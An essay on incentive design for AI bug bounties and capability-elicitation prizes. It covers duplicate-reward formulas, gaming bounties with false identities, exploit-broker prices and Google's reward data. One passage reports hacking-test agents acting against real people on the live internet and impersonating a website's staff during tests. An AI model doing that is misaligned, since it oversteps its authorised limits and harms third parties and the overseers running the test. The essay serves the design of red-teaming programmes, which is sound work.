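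In a fixed pool, attackers can profit even more than these figures suggest. Suppose Asha and Ben are the only winners in a $10,000 contest. They both find the same high-severity bug, and Asha alone finds another. Leaving aside the bonus for the best report, the 0.85 formula gives Asha 14.25 of the 18.5 points, so she receives $7,703. If she also reports the shared bug under a second name, her points rise by only 4%, but the total falls to 17.225 because that bug is now worth fewer points. Her payout rises to $8,602, and Ben's falls from $2,297 to $1,398.

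### Why these rules depend on identity checks

A finder considering submitting under a second name usually doesn't know whether anyone else has found the flaw. Under the 0.85 formula, adding a second name on a $10,000 finding loses the finder $1,500 if there is no rival and gains $567 if there is one real rival. The second name is therefore worth adding only if the chance of a rival is above about 73%. Under the 0.9 formula, the threshold falls to about 53%. Under an equal split, a second name loses the finder nothing and increases their share if there is a rival.

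0DIN's rule for serious flaws is therefore more exposed to false identities than the contest formulas, so it depends more on identity checks. A researcher can open an account with only an email address, a name and a country, but must show government-issued photo identification before being paid. Researchers must also complete American tax forms, wherever they live. Someone who opened five accounts with different email addresses would need five people's documents to collect five payments.

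An identity check cannot show whether two real people found a flaw independently. If Asha sends her jailbreak to a friend who reports it with a genuine passport, the programme will count two finders. Identity checks make this attack harder, because Asha must trust her friend to keep quiet and hand over the money, but the attack is still profitable. Checks also deter honest people who want to remain anonymous. 0DIN lets researchers hide their names in its published reports, but it must still know whom it is paying.

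Telling finders early how many others have reported the same flaw makes the attack of reporting it under several names much easier. Some contests use live judging, where judges classify reports while the contest is still open, so participants can see which bugs already have duplicates. Drastic Watermelon gives the example of someone who learns that three people, including themselves, have found a high-severity bug. Under the 0.9 formula, they would get 2.7 points. If they add two more names before the deadline, they get 3.94 points in total, or 46% more, with little risk that they were the only finder.

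Cantina also lets participants withdraw a finding at any time. Someone who learns early about duplicates could therefore submit a bug twice as a precaution, then withdraw the second report if no one else reported the bug. A programme that allows withdrawals should either keep counting withdrawn reports or stop accepting withdrawals once judging begins.

A bounty that shares rewards should therefore keep the number of duplicates secret until the grace window closes. A seven-day window need not delay payment, because 0DIN already allows itself two weeks to validate a report. A programme that pays only the first finder can safely tell people at once that their reports are duplicates, since submitting another copy earns nothing.

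### Halving the reward, lotteries and research grants

Eduardo Vela Nava, a security engineer at Google, asked whether a bounty could pay for duplicate reports fairly without inviting abuse. Vela Nava rejected paying every finder in full because some people would submit copies, which would be unfair to honest finders and would force security teams to investigate which reports were copied.

If everyone who reports a flaw before it is fixed shares the reward, the developer doesn't know how much to pay the first finder until the fix is ready, which can take a long time. Vela Nava considered paying the first finder $1,000 immediately and dividing another $1,000 among all the finders, including the first, when the fix was ready. With two finders, the first would get $1,500 and the second $500. This could cost the developer twice as much, and someone could still report the flaw under nine extra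 names and take $900 of the second payment. A grace window of a few days solves the timing problem at a lower cost, although it leaves out anyone who finds the flaw later.

Vela Nava suggested halving everyone's payment each time a duplicate arrives, to remove the profit from using extra names. A $1,000 reward becomes $500 each for two finders, $250 each for three, $125 each for four and about $62 each for five. A second name doubles the number of payments an attacker receives but halves each one, so the attacker gains nothing and the condition is met exactly.

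The payments are small, but no equal-payment rule that passes the test for every *n* can pay more. Each extra report must cut everyone's share by at least half, so four extra reports must cut it to a sixteenth or less. If five people found a $50,000 jailbreak, each would get at most $3,125. The developer would pay at most $15,625 in total, less than a third of what it would pay a single finder.

Halving also leaves honest finders open to sabotage. An attacker with one rival gets $500 whether they use one name or two, but the second name cuts the rival's payment from $500 to $250. Because this sabotage is free, identity checks are useful even under this rule. Cutting payments by slightly more than half would make the attacker lose money, but it would also make payments even smaller.

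Vela Nava's lottery keeps the halved total but gives it all to one finder chosen at random. Five finders would each have a 20% chance of winning about $313 instead of receiving $62. The average payment is the same, so extra names still do not help, and the winner gets a worthwhile sum. But the other four get nothing, and lawyers may object to a reward that depends on chance.

Under its October 2026 rules, Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, draws the order of contestants at random when several register for the same target. Each has up to three attempts, and the first to succeed wins the full prize for that target. Contestants do not need to rush to submit an attack before their rivals, because registering early does not improve their place in the draw.

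Pwn2Own contestants who draw a late slot can earn less money for equally good work, so the organisers separate cash from recognition. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories*, only the first demonstration wins the full cash award, but every successful entry gets full points toward the contest's overall title. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (2026) lists a fifth-round win that paid $7,500.

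Contestants can also earn fewer points for real duplicates. In Berlin, a team attacking Claude Code used one vulnerability that an earlier contestant had shown, and earned $20,000 and 2 points. A successful attack on OpenAI's Codex earned the same amount but 4 points. An AI bounty could give every independent finder full public credit but pay later ones less.

A lottery over the order of attempts is vulnerable to false identities because each extra name gives an attacker another chance of being drawn first. If an attacker and an honest contestant both have working attacks, entering twice raises the attacker's chance of going first from one half to two thirds. Pwn2Own limits this by allowing one registration per contestant for each target and one per company, requiring people to appear in person, and reserving the right to demand proof of identity. Contestants must also have earned at least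 $15,000 from the organisers' bounty programme over their careers, although up to ten registrations can be exempt.

Vela Nava concluded that paying for all duplicates was not worth the complexity and preferred research grants, which Google already offered. These grants pay the best bug hunters before they start looking for bugs, which compensates them for time spent on duplicates and on searches that find nothing. Nobody gains from manufacturing a duplicate, because the payment doesn't depend on what the researcher reports.

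For example, a developer with $50,000 could give ten invited researchers $2,000 each and reserve $30,000 for the first to find a universal jailbreak. The second finder would still have $2,000. But if nobody found one, the developer would have spent $20,000, while an ordinary bounty would have paid out nothing. The developer might also pay people who did very little work.

Grants work best when a developer already knows whom to trust. Choosing people by their record discourages false identities, since a new name has no record, but it also excludes talented newcomers. A developer could reserve a few grants for newcomers, as Pwn2Own does with its ten exemptions, or start them with a small grant and increase it after a useful report.

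### How the rules compare

First-only rules give finders the strongest reason to report quickly. A grace window weakens that reason only slightly if the number of reports is secret, because a finder who waits cannot know whether someone else's report has already opened the window. Audit contests and Pwn2Own remove the advantage of speed. That is acceptable for unreleased software, but a month-long contest could leave a dangerous jailbreak unreported for most of the month.

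Code4rena makes an exception for critical bugs in code that people are already using. If any reports of such a bug meet its conditions for prompt reporting, only those reports can earn money from the contest pool. An AI developer running a contest on a public model should adopt a similar rule, so that a participant who finds a jailbreak on the first day has a reason to report it immediately.

A shared reward best encourages quality when the better report earns more. The 30% bonus does this, but its value shrinks as the number of finders rises. On a $10,000 finding under the 0.85 formula, the best reporter earns an extra $1,275 with two finders and only $313 with five. 0DIN's top-up can be much larger if a weak report arrives alongside a strong one, although finders would need to know how 0DIN calculates it. In 2020 Mozilla also based payments on the outcome of its discussions with reporters,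 not on the first submission alone, so people could report early and increase their reward by improving their evidence later.

Judges need to distinguish a weak report of a known flaw from a useful addition, which can earn partial credit. Otherwise, someone could claim half of the basic reward by submitting a weak report under a second name. Judges should pay the better reporter for any extra evidence without letting the weak report reduce the value of the original discovery.

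An equal split also makes costs predictable. If a developer used the contest formulas to pay in dollars instead of points, it would save money each time it declared another report a duplicate. Under the 0.85 formula, it would owe $10,000 for a flaw with one finder but only $5,220 for a flaw with five. It could cut its bill by inventing finders, and the real finders would have trouble checking. With an equal split, the developer owes $10,000 however many finders there are, although finders may still worry that it has invented duplicates to favour someone else.

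Fairness is harder to measure. An equal split treats people who worked independently alike, but it can penalise teams. If two friends and one outside rival find the same $10,000 flaw, the friends get $5,000 between them by filing together, a quarter less than the $6,667 they would get by filing separately. Code4rena deliberately encouraged teams, and it reduces the total reward for a flaw as more reports of it come in. This helps teams that have no outside rivals, since two partners would share $10,000 by filing together but only $8,500 by filing separately.

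For a private AI bounty with one difficult target, splitting a fixed total equally among the finders is the most practical approach. Participants have already given their names, which makes false identities harder to use. The developer should set a grace window of two to seven days, define the top-up for better reports, and reveal the number of finders only after the window closes. A public programme that cannot check identities is safer if it gives the main reward only to the first finder, gives later finders full credit, and makes a small payment when a duplicate adds something the developer can use.

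## Rewarding evidence of dangerous capabilities

A capability finding measures what a model can do, such as solving 35% of a set of hacking tasks when given certain tools, whereas a jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed. There may be nothing to patch after a capability finding, because the skills that let a model attack a network also help it defend one. The developer can still add safeguards, limit access or delay a release, so a finding is most valuable when it could change one of those decisions.

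A capability score is also never final, since better elicitation can raise it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples from hacking tests. Meta reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory error, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with simple changes to the software around the model. On another test, five weeks of work raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92%.

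Sometimes an evaluator can find more capability just by letting the model work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models could process on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was roughly 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

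A second report of a capability is usually worth more than a second report of a jailbreak, because a surprisingly high capability score could come from a mistake in the test. If another team reaches the same score independently, a mistake is less likely.

### Paying for each point added to the record

A sponsor can avoid deciding whether two methods are the same by paying only for improvements to the best verified score. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hidden test (a set of tasks that entrants never see), and the sponsor offers $1,000 for each percentage point added to the record. Asha raises the record to 35% and earns $15,000. Ben raises it to 50% and earns another $15,000. A third person who also reaches 50% earns nothing from this fund, whatever method they used. The sponsor pays at most $80,000, for raising the record from 20% to 100%.

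Breaking one improvement into small steps does not increase the total. If the record moves from *r*₀ to *r*₁ and then to *r*₂, the payments are:

1,000 × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + 1,000 × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) = 1,000 × (*r*₂ − *r*₀)

If Asha already has a method that reaches 50%, she can report it and collect $30,000. If she reports 35% first and saves the rest, Ben might reach 50% before she reports again, and she would lose $15,000. A 20% chance of that would cost her $3,000 on average, and she gains nothing by taking the risk.

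A fixed fee for each new record encourages people to improve records by small amounts. The pole vaulter Armand Duplantis first broke the world record in 2020 and has since raised it 14 times, by one centimetre each time, according to *Married man 'Mondo' Duplantis says trying for pole vault records* (Maguire, 2026). Under a fixed fee, he would be paid 14 times for these improvements but only once for a single 14-centimetre improvement. The table compares a $5,000 fee with payment per point.

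| What Asha reports | Her earnings at $1,000 a point | Her earnings at $5,000 a record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at once | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 35%, then 50% | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 30 improvements of one point each | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 35%, but Ben reports 50% before she does | $15,000 | $5,000 |

The price per point can vary. If scores above 50% would be more alarming, the sponsor could pay $500 a point up to 50% and $1,300 a point after that. As long as the sponsor fixes the prices in advance, the maximum would still be $80,000, and advancing in small steps would still earn nothing extra.

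Paying by the point also makes careless internal testing expensive. If a developer starts the record at 20% when a few more days of work would have reached 35%, an outsider can do that work and collect $15,000. Whenever a new model comes out, the developer needs to test it with the best existing method and reset the record. Otherwise, the first person to run an old method on the new model would be paid for progress the developer made in building it.

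This payment is still a proposal for dangerous capabilities, but the Hutter Prize has used a similar one since 2006 for programs that compress a text file taken from Wikipedia. It multiplies a nominal fund, now €500,000, by the percentage by which an entry shrinks the previous record. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards totaling €37,895, so a sponsor can advertise a large fund and pay out much less.

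Paying by percentage slightly favours small steps, because each new record makes the next percentage easier to reach. Shrinking a file from 100 megabytes to 80 in one step is a 20% improvement, worth €100,000. Shrinking it to 90 first and then to 80 gives improvements of 10% and 11.1%, worth €105,556 in total. The Hutter Prize limits this with a minimum improvement of 1% and a rule that anyone who beats their own record within 30 days withdraws the earlier entry. In August and September 2006, Alexander Rhatushnyak submitted six successively better programs in five weeks. The last one replaced the others and earned a single award of €3,416.

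A prize can go unclaimed when the record is already hard to beat. Nobody won the Hutter Prize for nearly a year after its organisers enlarged the contest in early 2020. From January 2021 they eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day, and *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that they did this gradually so that the first person to notice could not claim a quick win. A sponsor of capability tests could raise the price per point gradually too, although entrants may wait for a higher price.

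### Verifying the score

Entrants should submit a method for the sponsor to run, since a score they measured themselves proves little. In AI the method is usually a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and software that let a model work through a long task. Stanford AIMS is already using this format on a harmless subject in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to November 2026. Teams submit code that predicts which questions AI systems will answer correctly. The organisers run the code on unreleased data, then review the top entries by hand. Winners get recognition instead of cash.

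Even on a hidden test, repeated attempts can produce a false record. If a method has an independent 35% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and someone submits it 20 times, the best run will score about 44% on average, and the sponsor would owe about $9,000 for a gain due only to luck. The sponsor should limit the number of entries, rerun any apparent record several times on unused tasks, and base the payment on the average score from those reruns. Requiring a minimum improvement, such as five points, would also help.

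The rules must also specify how many tokens and attempts the model gets, since extra attempts raise a score just as they help someone retrying an unreliable jailbreak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed models up to 30 million tokens and 999 submissions per run, far more than many tests allow. If entrants can choose these limits, they can raise their scores by running somebody else's method for longer. The sponsor can test larger budgets itself before the contest opens, then keep a separate record for each budget.

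A correct answer does not always show that an agent can do the task. For example, the agent may have found the answer in a file someone forgot to delete. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that bugs in the test software can distort a pass rate, and recommends reading the records of what the agent did.

The test needs enough hard tasks to measure the next model too. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had too few hard tasks in its own tests. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best agents had little room left to improve their scores, even on an enlarged set of tasks. On a test like that, the sponsor would soon pay out the whole $80,000 and still not know the limit of the model's abilities.

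### Paying others to confirm the result

The record payment gives nobody a reason to check the current record. A sponsor can pay for this separately, for example by offering two teams $5,000 each to confirm a score that would affect a release decision. This would raise the maximum cost from $80,000 to $90,000. Limiting the number of teams and choosing them in advance also prevents people from collecting confirmation fees under several names.

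The confirming teams must not see Asha's method, because they could earn the fee by copying it and might repeat any mistakes in it. The sponsor can check for itself whether the method works a second time, but it needs the other teams to show whether people who start from scratch reach a similar score, and how much effort that takes. The sponsor should also keep Asha's score from the teams so that they don't stop as soon as they match it.

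Each team should get its fee for a serious, documented attempt, whatever it scores. A team paid only for agreeing with Asha would have a reason to search for a favourable run. If a team beats the record, it should also get the ordinary payment for the extra points.

When a second team fails to reproduce a first team's score, that is weak evidence against the score, because the second team may have worse tools. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a hacking contest with 62 challenges. An outside team's agent solved 20, while the three agents from Petrov and Volkov's own organisation, Palisade Research, solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A sponsor that asked only Palisade to confirm the score of 20 might have wrongly rejected it.

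Paying people to confirm a finding while keeping the methods hidden is also a proposal. The contests described next let teams attempt the same tasks separately, but paid them for high scores rather than for matching results.

### Programmes that have paid for elicitation and tests

Petrov and Volkov proposed "elicitation bounties" after a smaller contest earlier that month with a prize pool of $7,500. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the top agent ranked 20th among 403 registered teams. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another only 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges. This suggests the capability was easy to elicit, although a harder contest might have shown a difference between the two agents.

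The result is weaker evidence that outsiders do better than an organisation's own staff. Palisade's own entry used Claude Code with little modification and also solved 19 challenges, finishing one place behind the winning agent. Outsiders had a clear advantage only in Cyber Apocalypse. Recruiting them was also difficult. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one uninvited company joined.

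Other programmes have paid for the tests. METR offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete a new task for AI agents, so a 20-hour task earned $6,000. It paid out more than $100,000. Contributors had to keep their tasks off the public web and away from AI assistants that might be trained on them, because a model that has seen the solution could pass without having the ability being tested.

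METR's payment gave contributors a reason to exaggerate how hard their tasks were. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the contributor had to recruit someone to try the task, and both earned more if that person reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but disliked the incentive. METR's data also listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. Leaving out tasks with estimated times barely changed the contributor's reproduction of METR's main result, so the damage was probably small. But measuring times properly is expensive. METR spent more than $150,000 to have people complete tasks under observation.

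In November 2024 METR stopped accepting submissions. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* invites people to apply for contract work on tasks instead.

AISI opened its own bounty that autumn for tests of whether AI agents can act independently in dangerous ways, and for scaffolds that improve agents' performance. Applicants had to submit a design first, and AISI extended the deadline to December 14 because interest was unexpectedly high. Applicants whose test designs passed received £2,000 for computing costs. Final submissions were due by March 2025, and AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. Buying a scaffold has an advantage over paying for a score because AISI can reuse the scaffold on the next model.

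AISI also moved toward contracts. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a government procurement notice on Find Tender, records an agreement signed on July 1, 2025, after 18 organisations bid. A contract lets the buyer vet people before they see anything sensitive and pay them for steady work, but like a research grant, it may exclude talented newcomers.

Later prizes have mostly rewarded related kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that its SafeBench competition gave $250,000 to eight new safety benchmarks. Palisade's Misalignment Bounty, in August and September 2025, paid for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users did not intend. Such examples show what an agent tends to do rather than the most it can do.

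### Who can safely take part

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested paying members of the public who find capabilities beyond those found in internal tests, and noted that nobody vets these people in advance. This lack of vetting is acceptable for ordinary hacking puzzles, but in biology the test questions, the model's answers and the successful method could all help someone build a weapon.

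Developers already vet people who look for universal jailbreaks in biology. For its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted testers and asked other applicants for a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Capability tests need at least as much care, because a good entrant may learn how to get dangerous help without defeating any safeguard.

Safeguards can hide a capability, so testers have to measure it on a version of the model without them. The developer has good reason not to share that version, but could run entrants' code on it in a closed system and return only the score. Entrants could practise on harmless tasks with the public model, but not seeing where a method failed would make it harder to improve, so the score might still understate the capability. Models that anyone can download avoid the access problem, but then a sponsor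 must decide whether to count capabilities that an entrant added by further training.

Another option is to give specialists from rival companies access to the model. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a charity called SFC offered $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which one AI company helps examine another under an independent supervisor. The inspections are meant to find risks before release, such as a model escaping from its test environment. This arrangement could also supply expert staff for capability tests, although a competitor would learn a great deal about the model.

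Agents can cause harm during a test. In an AISI hacking test in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI said its own design choices partly enabled this. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents from another organisation's test probing Epoch's site and impersonating its staff in October, though they accessed no private data. Since even a professional institute can lose control of a test, a sponsor should run hacking agents itself, on machines with no internet access, rather than let hundreds of entrants run them from home.

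Grading can cost as much as the prizes. Hacking contests are cheap to score because each challenge hides a unique piece of text that proves the agent solved it. A plan for a laboratory experiment has no such marker, so an expert has to read it. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounty received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. If an expert charging $150 an hour spent an hour on each submission, reading them would cost $44,250, more than half the maximum payout in the record example. AISI's two-stage process reduces this cost because staff can reject a poor design before anyone builds it.

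## Setting the amount against a finder's other options

Someone with a working exploit or jailbreak can report it, sell it, use it, publish it to build a reputation, or keep it. Selling may bring in the most money, but it can take months and may be illegal. Publishing pays nothing directly, but it is immediate and can lead to paid work. A finder who keeps a flaw loses nothing until someone else reports it.

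A developer doesn't have to outbid all of these options. The amount matters for finders who fall between two extremes. No realistic bounty will persuade a person who wants to use a jailbreak to build a weapon, and some people would report it without payment.

### What exploit brokers offer

Exploit brokers are companies that buy and resell undisclosed software vulnerabilities, usually to governments. They pay most for attacks that take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compiled public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, listed $5 million to $7 million for such an attack on an iPhone, $5 million for Android, and $2 million to $3 million for a one-click attack through the Chrome browser. The top price at Zerodium, an older rival, was about $2.5 million. The news site ForkLog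 reports that this price stopped looking attractive as richer buyers arrived and faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits.

These figures are offers, and sellers may receive more or less. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks leaked invoices and government statements well above brokers' listed prices as evidence of what exploits sell for, including the $20 million offered by the Russian broker Operation Zero. According to SecurityWeek, the head of Operation Zero said its rivals probably paid more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them.

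Better evidence of actual sales comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Tsyrklevich (2015) used them in *Hacking Team* to reconstruct the company's exploit purchases. Vitaliy Toropov, a freelance developer, sold the company exploits for Adobe's Flash software at $39,000 to $45,000 each and remained free to sell them to others. He charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. A broker asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, so two non-exclusive sales would have earned it more than one exclusive sale. But each additional buyer who uses an exploit makes the software's vendor more likely to discover the flaw.

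Some sales are also crimes. A former general manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling stolen exploit components to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice says the contracts provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for support. CyberScoop reports that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero as the broker, which the US Treasury has since sanctioned. An independent American finder who has stolen nothing would still break the law by selling to a sanctioned company.

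### What went wrong when Miller sold two exploits

The security researcher Charlie Miller had worked at the US National Security Agency for five years and knew people in government, yet he found it hard to sell an exploit. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two attempts. In 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program, which his former employer did not clear for release until July 2006. One government organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. The deal depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, so he handed it over for testing.

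After two weeks without an answer, Miller published a hash of the exploit. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it could later prove that he had the file on that date without revealing its contents. A few days later he accepted $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on that version. An acquaintance who had found the buyer took 10%.

The second attempt failed. Miller was helping someone sell a PowerPoint flaw discovered on January 20, 2007. Offers started at $5,000, and they agreed on $12,000 with a security company, then learned that Microsoft had released a patch on February 13. Miller jokingly cited the case against Eric Rescorla's argument that two people rarely find the same vulnerability.

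Miller's buyers couldn't judge an exploit without seeing it, and once they had seen it, they could use it without paying. Even a description can give too much away, because a buyer who knows roughly where to look may find the flaw alone. The buyer also risks being cheated. Hacking Team apparently bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from one seller, and it insisted on a three-day test before its first purchase from Toropov. Exclusive rights are hard to enforce because the seller still knows the flaw and may sell it again under another name.

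A bounty avoids some of these problems. The finder knows whom to contact and roughly what the flaw is worth, and the developer doesn't need exclusive rights to fix it. But the finder must still reveal everything before being paid, so a developer that rejects valid reports will soon lose finders to other buyers.

### How instalments shift the risk of rediscovery

Brokers protect themselves against rediscovery by paying in instalments. They typically pay half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody else has discovered the flaw, and the rest after another 30 days, according to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018). Toropov's contracts were similar. When a vendor patched the flaw behind one of his exploits within a month of the sale, he gave Hacking Team another exploit free.

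Suppose Asha sells an exploit for $100,000 on these terms, and each month there is a 15% chance that someone else finds the flaw and gets it patched. On average she receives:

50,000 + 0.85 × 25,000 + 0.85² × 25,000 = about $89,300

Asha also has to complete the sale. A broker told Miller that high-value deals usually took one or two months. If she waits two months and anyone else finds the flaw in that time, she gets nothing.

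| Chance of discovery each month | Average payment if she sells today | Average payment if the sale takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 15% | $89,300 | $64,500 |
| 40% | $74,000 | $26,600 |

A bounty that pays in full on validation removes this risk. Asha could still lose the reward to someone who reported the flaw before her, but once the developer has accepted her report as the first, later discoveries don't reduce her payment. The exception is a grace window, under which she might have to share the reward with people who report within a few days. With a 15% monthly risk and a two-month sale, a guaranteed $65,000 is worth slightly more to her than the broker's $100,000.

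AI may be making the brokers' terms worse for sellers. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that an exploit for software that AI models search heavily should no longer count as a full zero-day, because buyers must assume that someone else will find it soon. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month doubled in 2026. Some deals on criminal forums still closed quickly, in under six hours, according to a study of adverts from January to October 2026 described in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026).

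For the few exploits that brokers want most, instalments don't close the gap. Even with a 40% monthly risk and a two-month wait, a $5 million offer is worth about $1.3 million on average. *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* (Cluley, 2012) reports a 2012 talk in which the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argued that software companies would never win a bidding war with governments. That may be true of phone exploits, but most flaws have no such buyer.

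### Auctions and other ways to set a price

Miller also discusses five market designs that the researcher Rainer Böhme compared. In a bug challenge, the vendor offers a reward, as in an ordinary bounty. In a bug auction, the price changes until a finder accepts it. Vulnerability brokers, in Böhme's sense, share flaws with vendors and paying subscribers to help them protect themselves. Cyber-insurance covers a company's losses and doesn't pay finders directly.

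The fifth design, exploit derivatives, would let people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a security event happens. A finder could buy contracts cheaply, publish the flaw and collect the payout, without finding a buyer or proving anything in private. Miller doubted that such a market would attract enough traders, and expected traders to copy any purchase by a well-known researcher. Even if the market worked, it would be a bad design for dangerous AI flaws because it would pay people to make the event happen.

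Auctions are more promising. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) builds on a proposal by Stuart Schechter in which the reward starts low, rises until someone reports a flaw, and then returns to its starting point. If it starts at $100 and rises by $1 a day, a flaw reported after 14 days without a report earns $114. Ozment recognised this as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the price rises until a seller accepts. The developer doesn't have to guess the right price, and a large unclaimed reward suggests that flaws have become expensive to find. Finders may wait for a higher reward, but they risk someone else claiming it first.

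The developer can also calculate the most it will spend. If the reward starts at *R*₀ and rises by *r* a day for *t* days, and people report *v* flaws, the total is at most:

*r* × *t* + *v* × *R*₀

A bounty that starts at $10,000 and rises by $100 a day for 180 days would cost at most $58,000 for four jailbreaks: $40,000 in starting amounts and $18,000 in daily increases. Ozment suggests starting high to attract people who must first learn the product, and having a trusted third party hold the money so that the developer can't end the auction early.

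Ozment worried mainly that a finder could report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the flaw to attackers before the patch was ready. He proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the patch. But this brings back the risk that paying on validation had removed. If Ben independently finds Asha's jailbreak and misuses it, Asha loses part of her reward although she did nothing wrong. More honest finders will lose money this way as duplicate discoveries become more common.

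### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, the programme's first substantial increase since 2013. Some low-priority products kept their old rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analyses 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Its co-authors include Eduardo Vela Nava, who proposed halving rewards for duplicates.

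After the increase, Google received an average of 12.94 more bugs a month, a rise of about 37%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.86 to 22.02, so the true change could be much smaller or larger. The average reward paid rose by 177%. Dividing the percentage change in bugs by the percentage change in reward gives an elasticity of about 0.21, meaning that doubling the reward goes with about 21% more bugs.

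| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4; 48.3 | $1,507; $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9; 15.3 | $2,292; $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports ("high merit") | 1.5; 4.7 | $5,064; $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The elasticity was highest, at 7.24, for bugs in Google's most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0. But these bugs were rare, so the interval is wide, from 2.20 to 32.44. The published shares imply that they rose from about one every three months to just over three a month. The elasticity varied little with severity, which measures how damaging the attack is.

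A higher reward is expensive because the developer also pays more for bugs it would have received anyway. In these figures, Google's average monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward. For exceptional reports, the extra cost was about $16,800 each, not far above the $13,000 average.

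Existing participants found more of the high-value bugs after the change, while medium-priority products made up a smaller share of the total. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters are either professionals, who go after the higher rewards, or people who come across bugs while using Google's products and care little about the exact amount.

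The evidence that the reward caused the overall increase is weaker. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 estimated 10.08 extra bugs a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16, so there may have been no jump. The evidence is stronger for Tier 0, where the same test estimated a jump of 2.34 bugs a month (p = 0.028). Two other Google programmes that left their posted rewards unchanged had no significant rise in high-value bugs, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

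Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed Cloud bugs, which had been about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared, although Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports still rose. Removing them may hide a real effect, because a large grant drew top researchers away from the remaining programme that December. The study couldn't measure how many bugs there were to find, or rule out changes in what brokers were paying. It also can't show how many duplicate reports the higher rewards attracted, because Wang and colleagues counted each bug only once.

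### How far this applies to jailbreaks

The Google results support raising rewards for the hardest and most harmful jailbreaks rather than for all of them. A private programme may see a smaller effect, because part of Google's increase came from productive newcomers, who can't join a programme that admits only people the developer already knows. A developer can also offer more and still get nothing if the model has no universal jailbreak. The data end in 2024, before AI tools changed how people search for flaws, so the exact elasticities are a poor basis for setting a reward now.

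Brokers' prices are no guide to what a jailbreak is worth either. A government that buys a phone exploit wants access to someone else's phone, but a jailbreak only gives the buyer answers from a model. A jailbreak may also be a short piece of text that a buyer can copy and resell, and the developer can block it without waiting for anyone to install an update. For these reasons, prices are probably lower and deals short-lived, but there may still be buyers.

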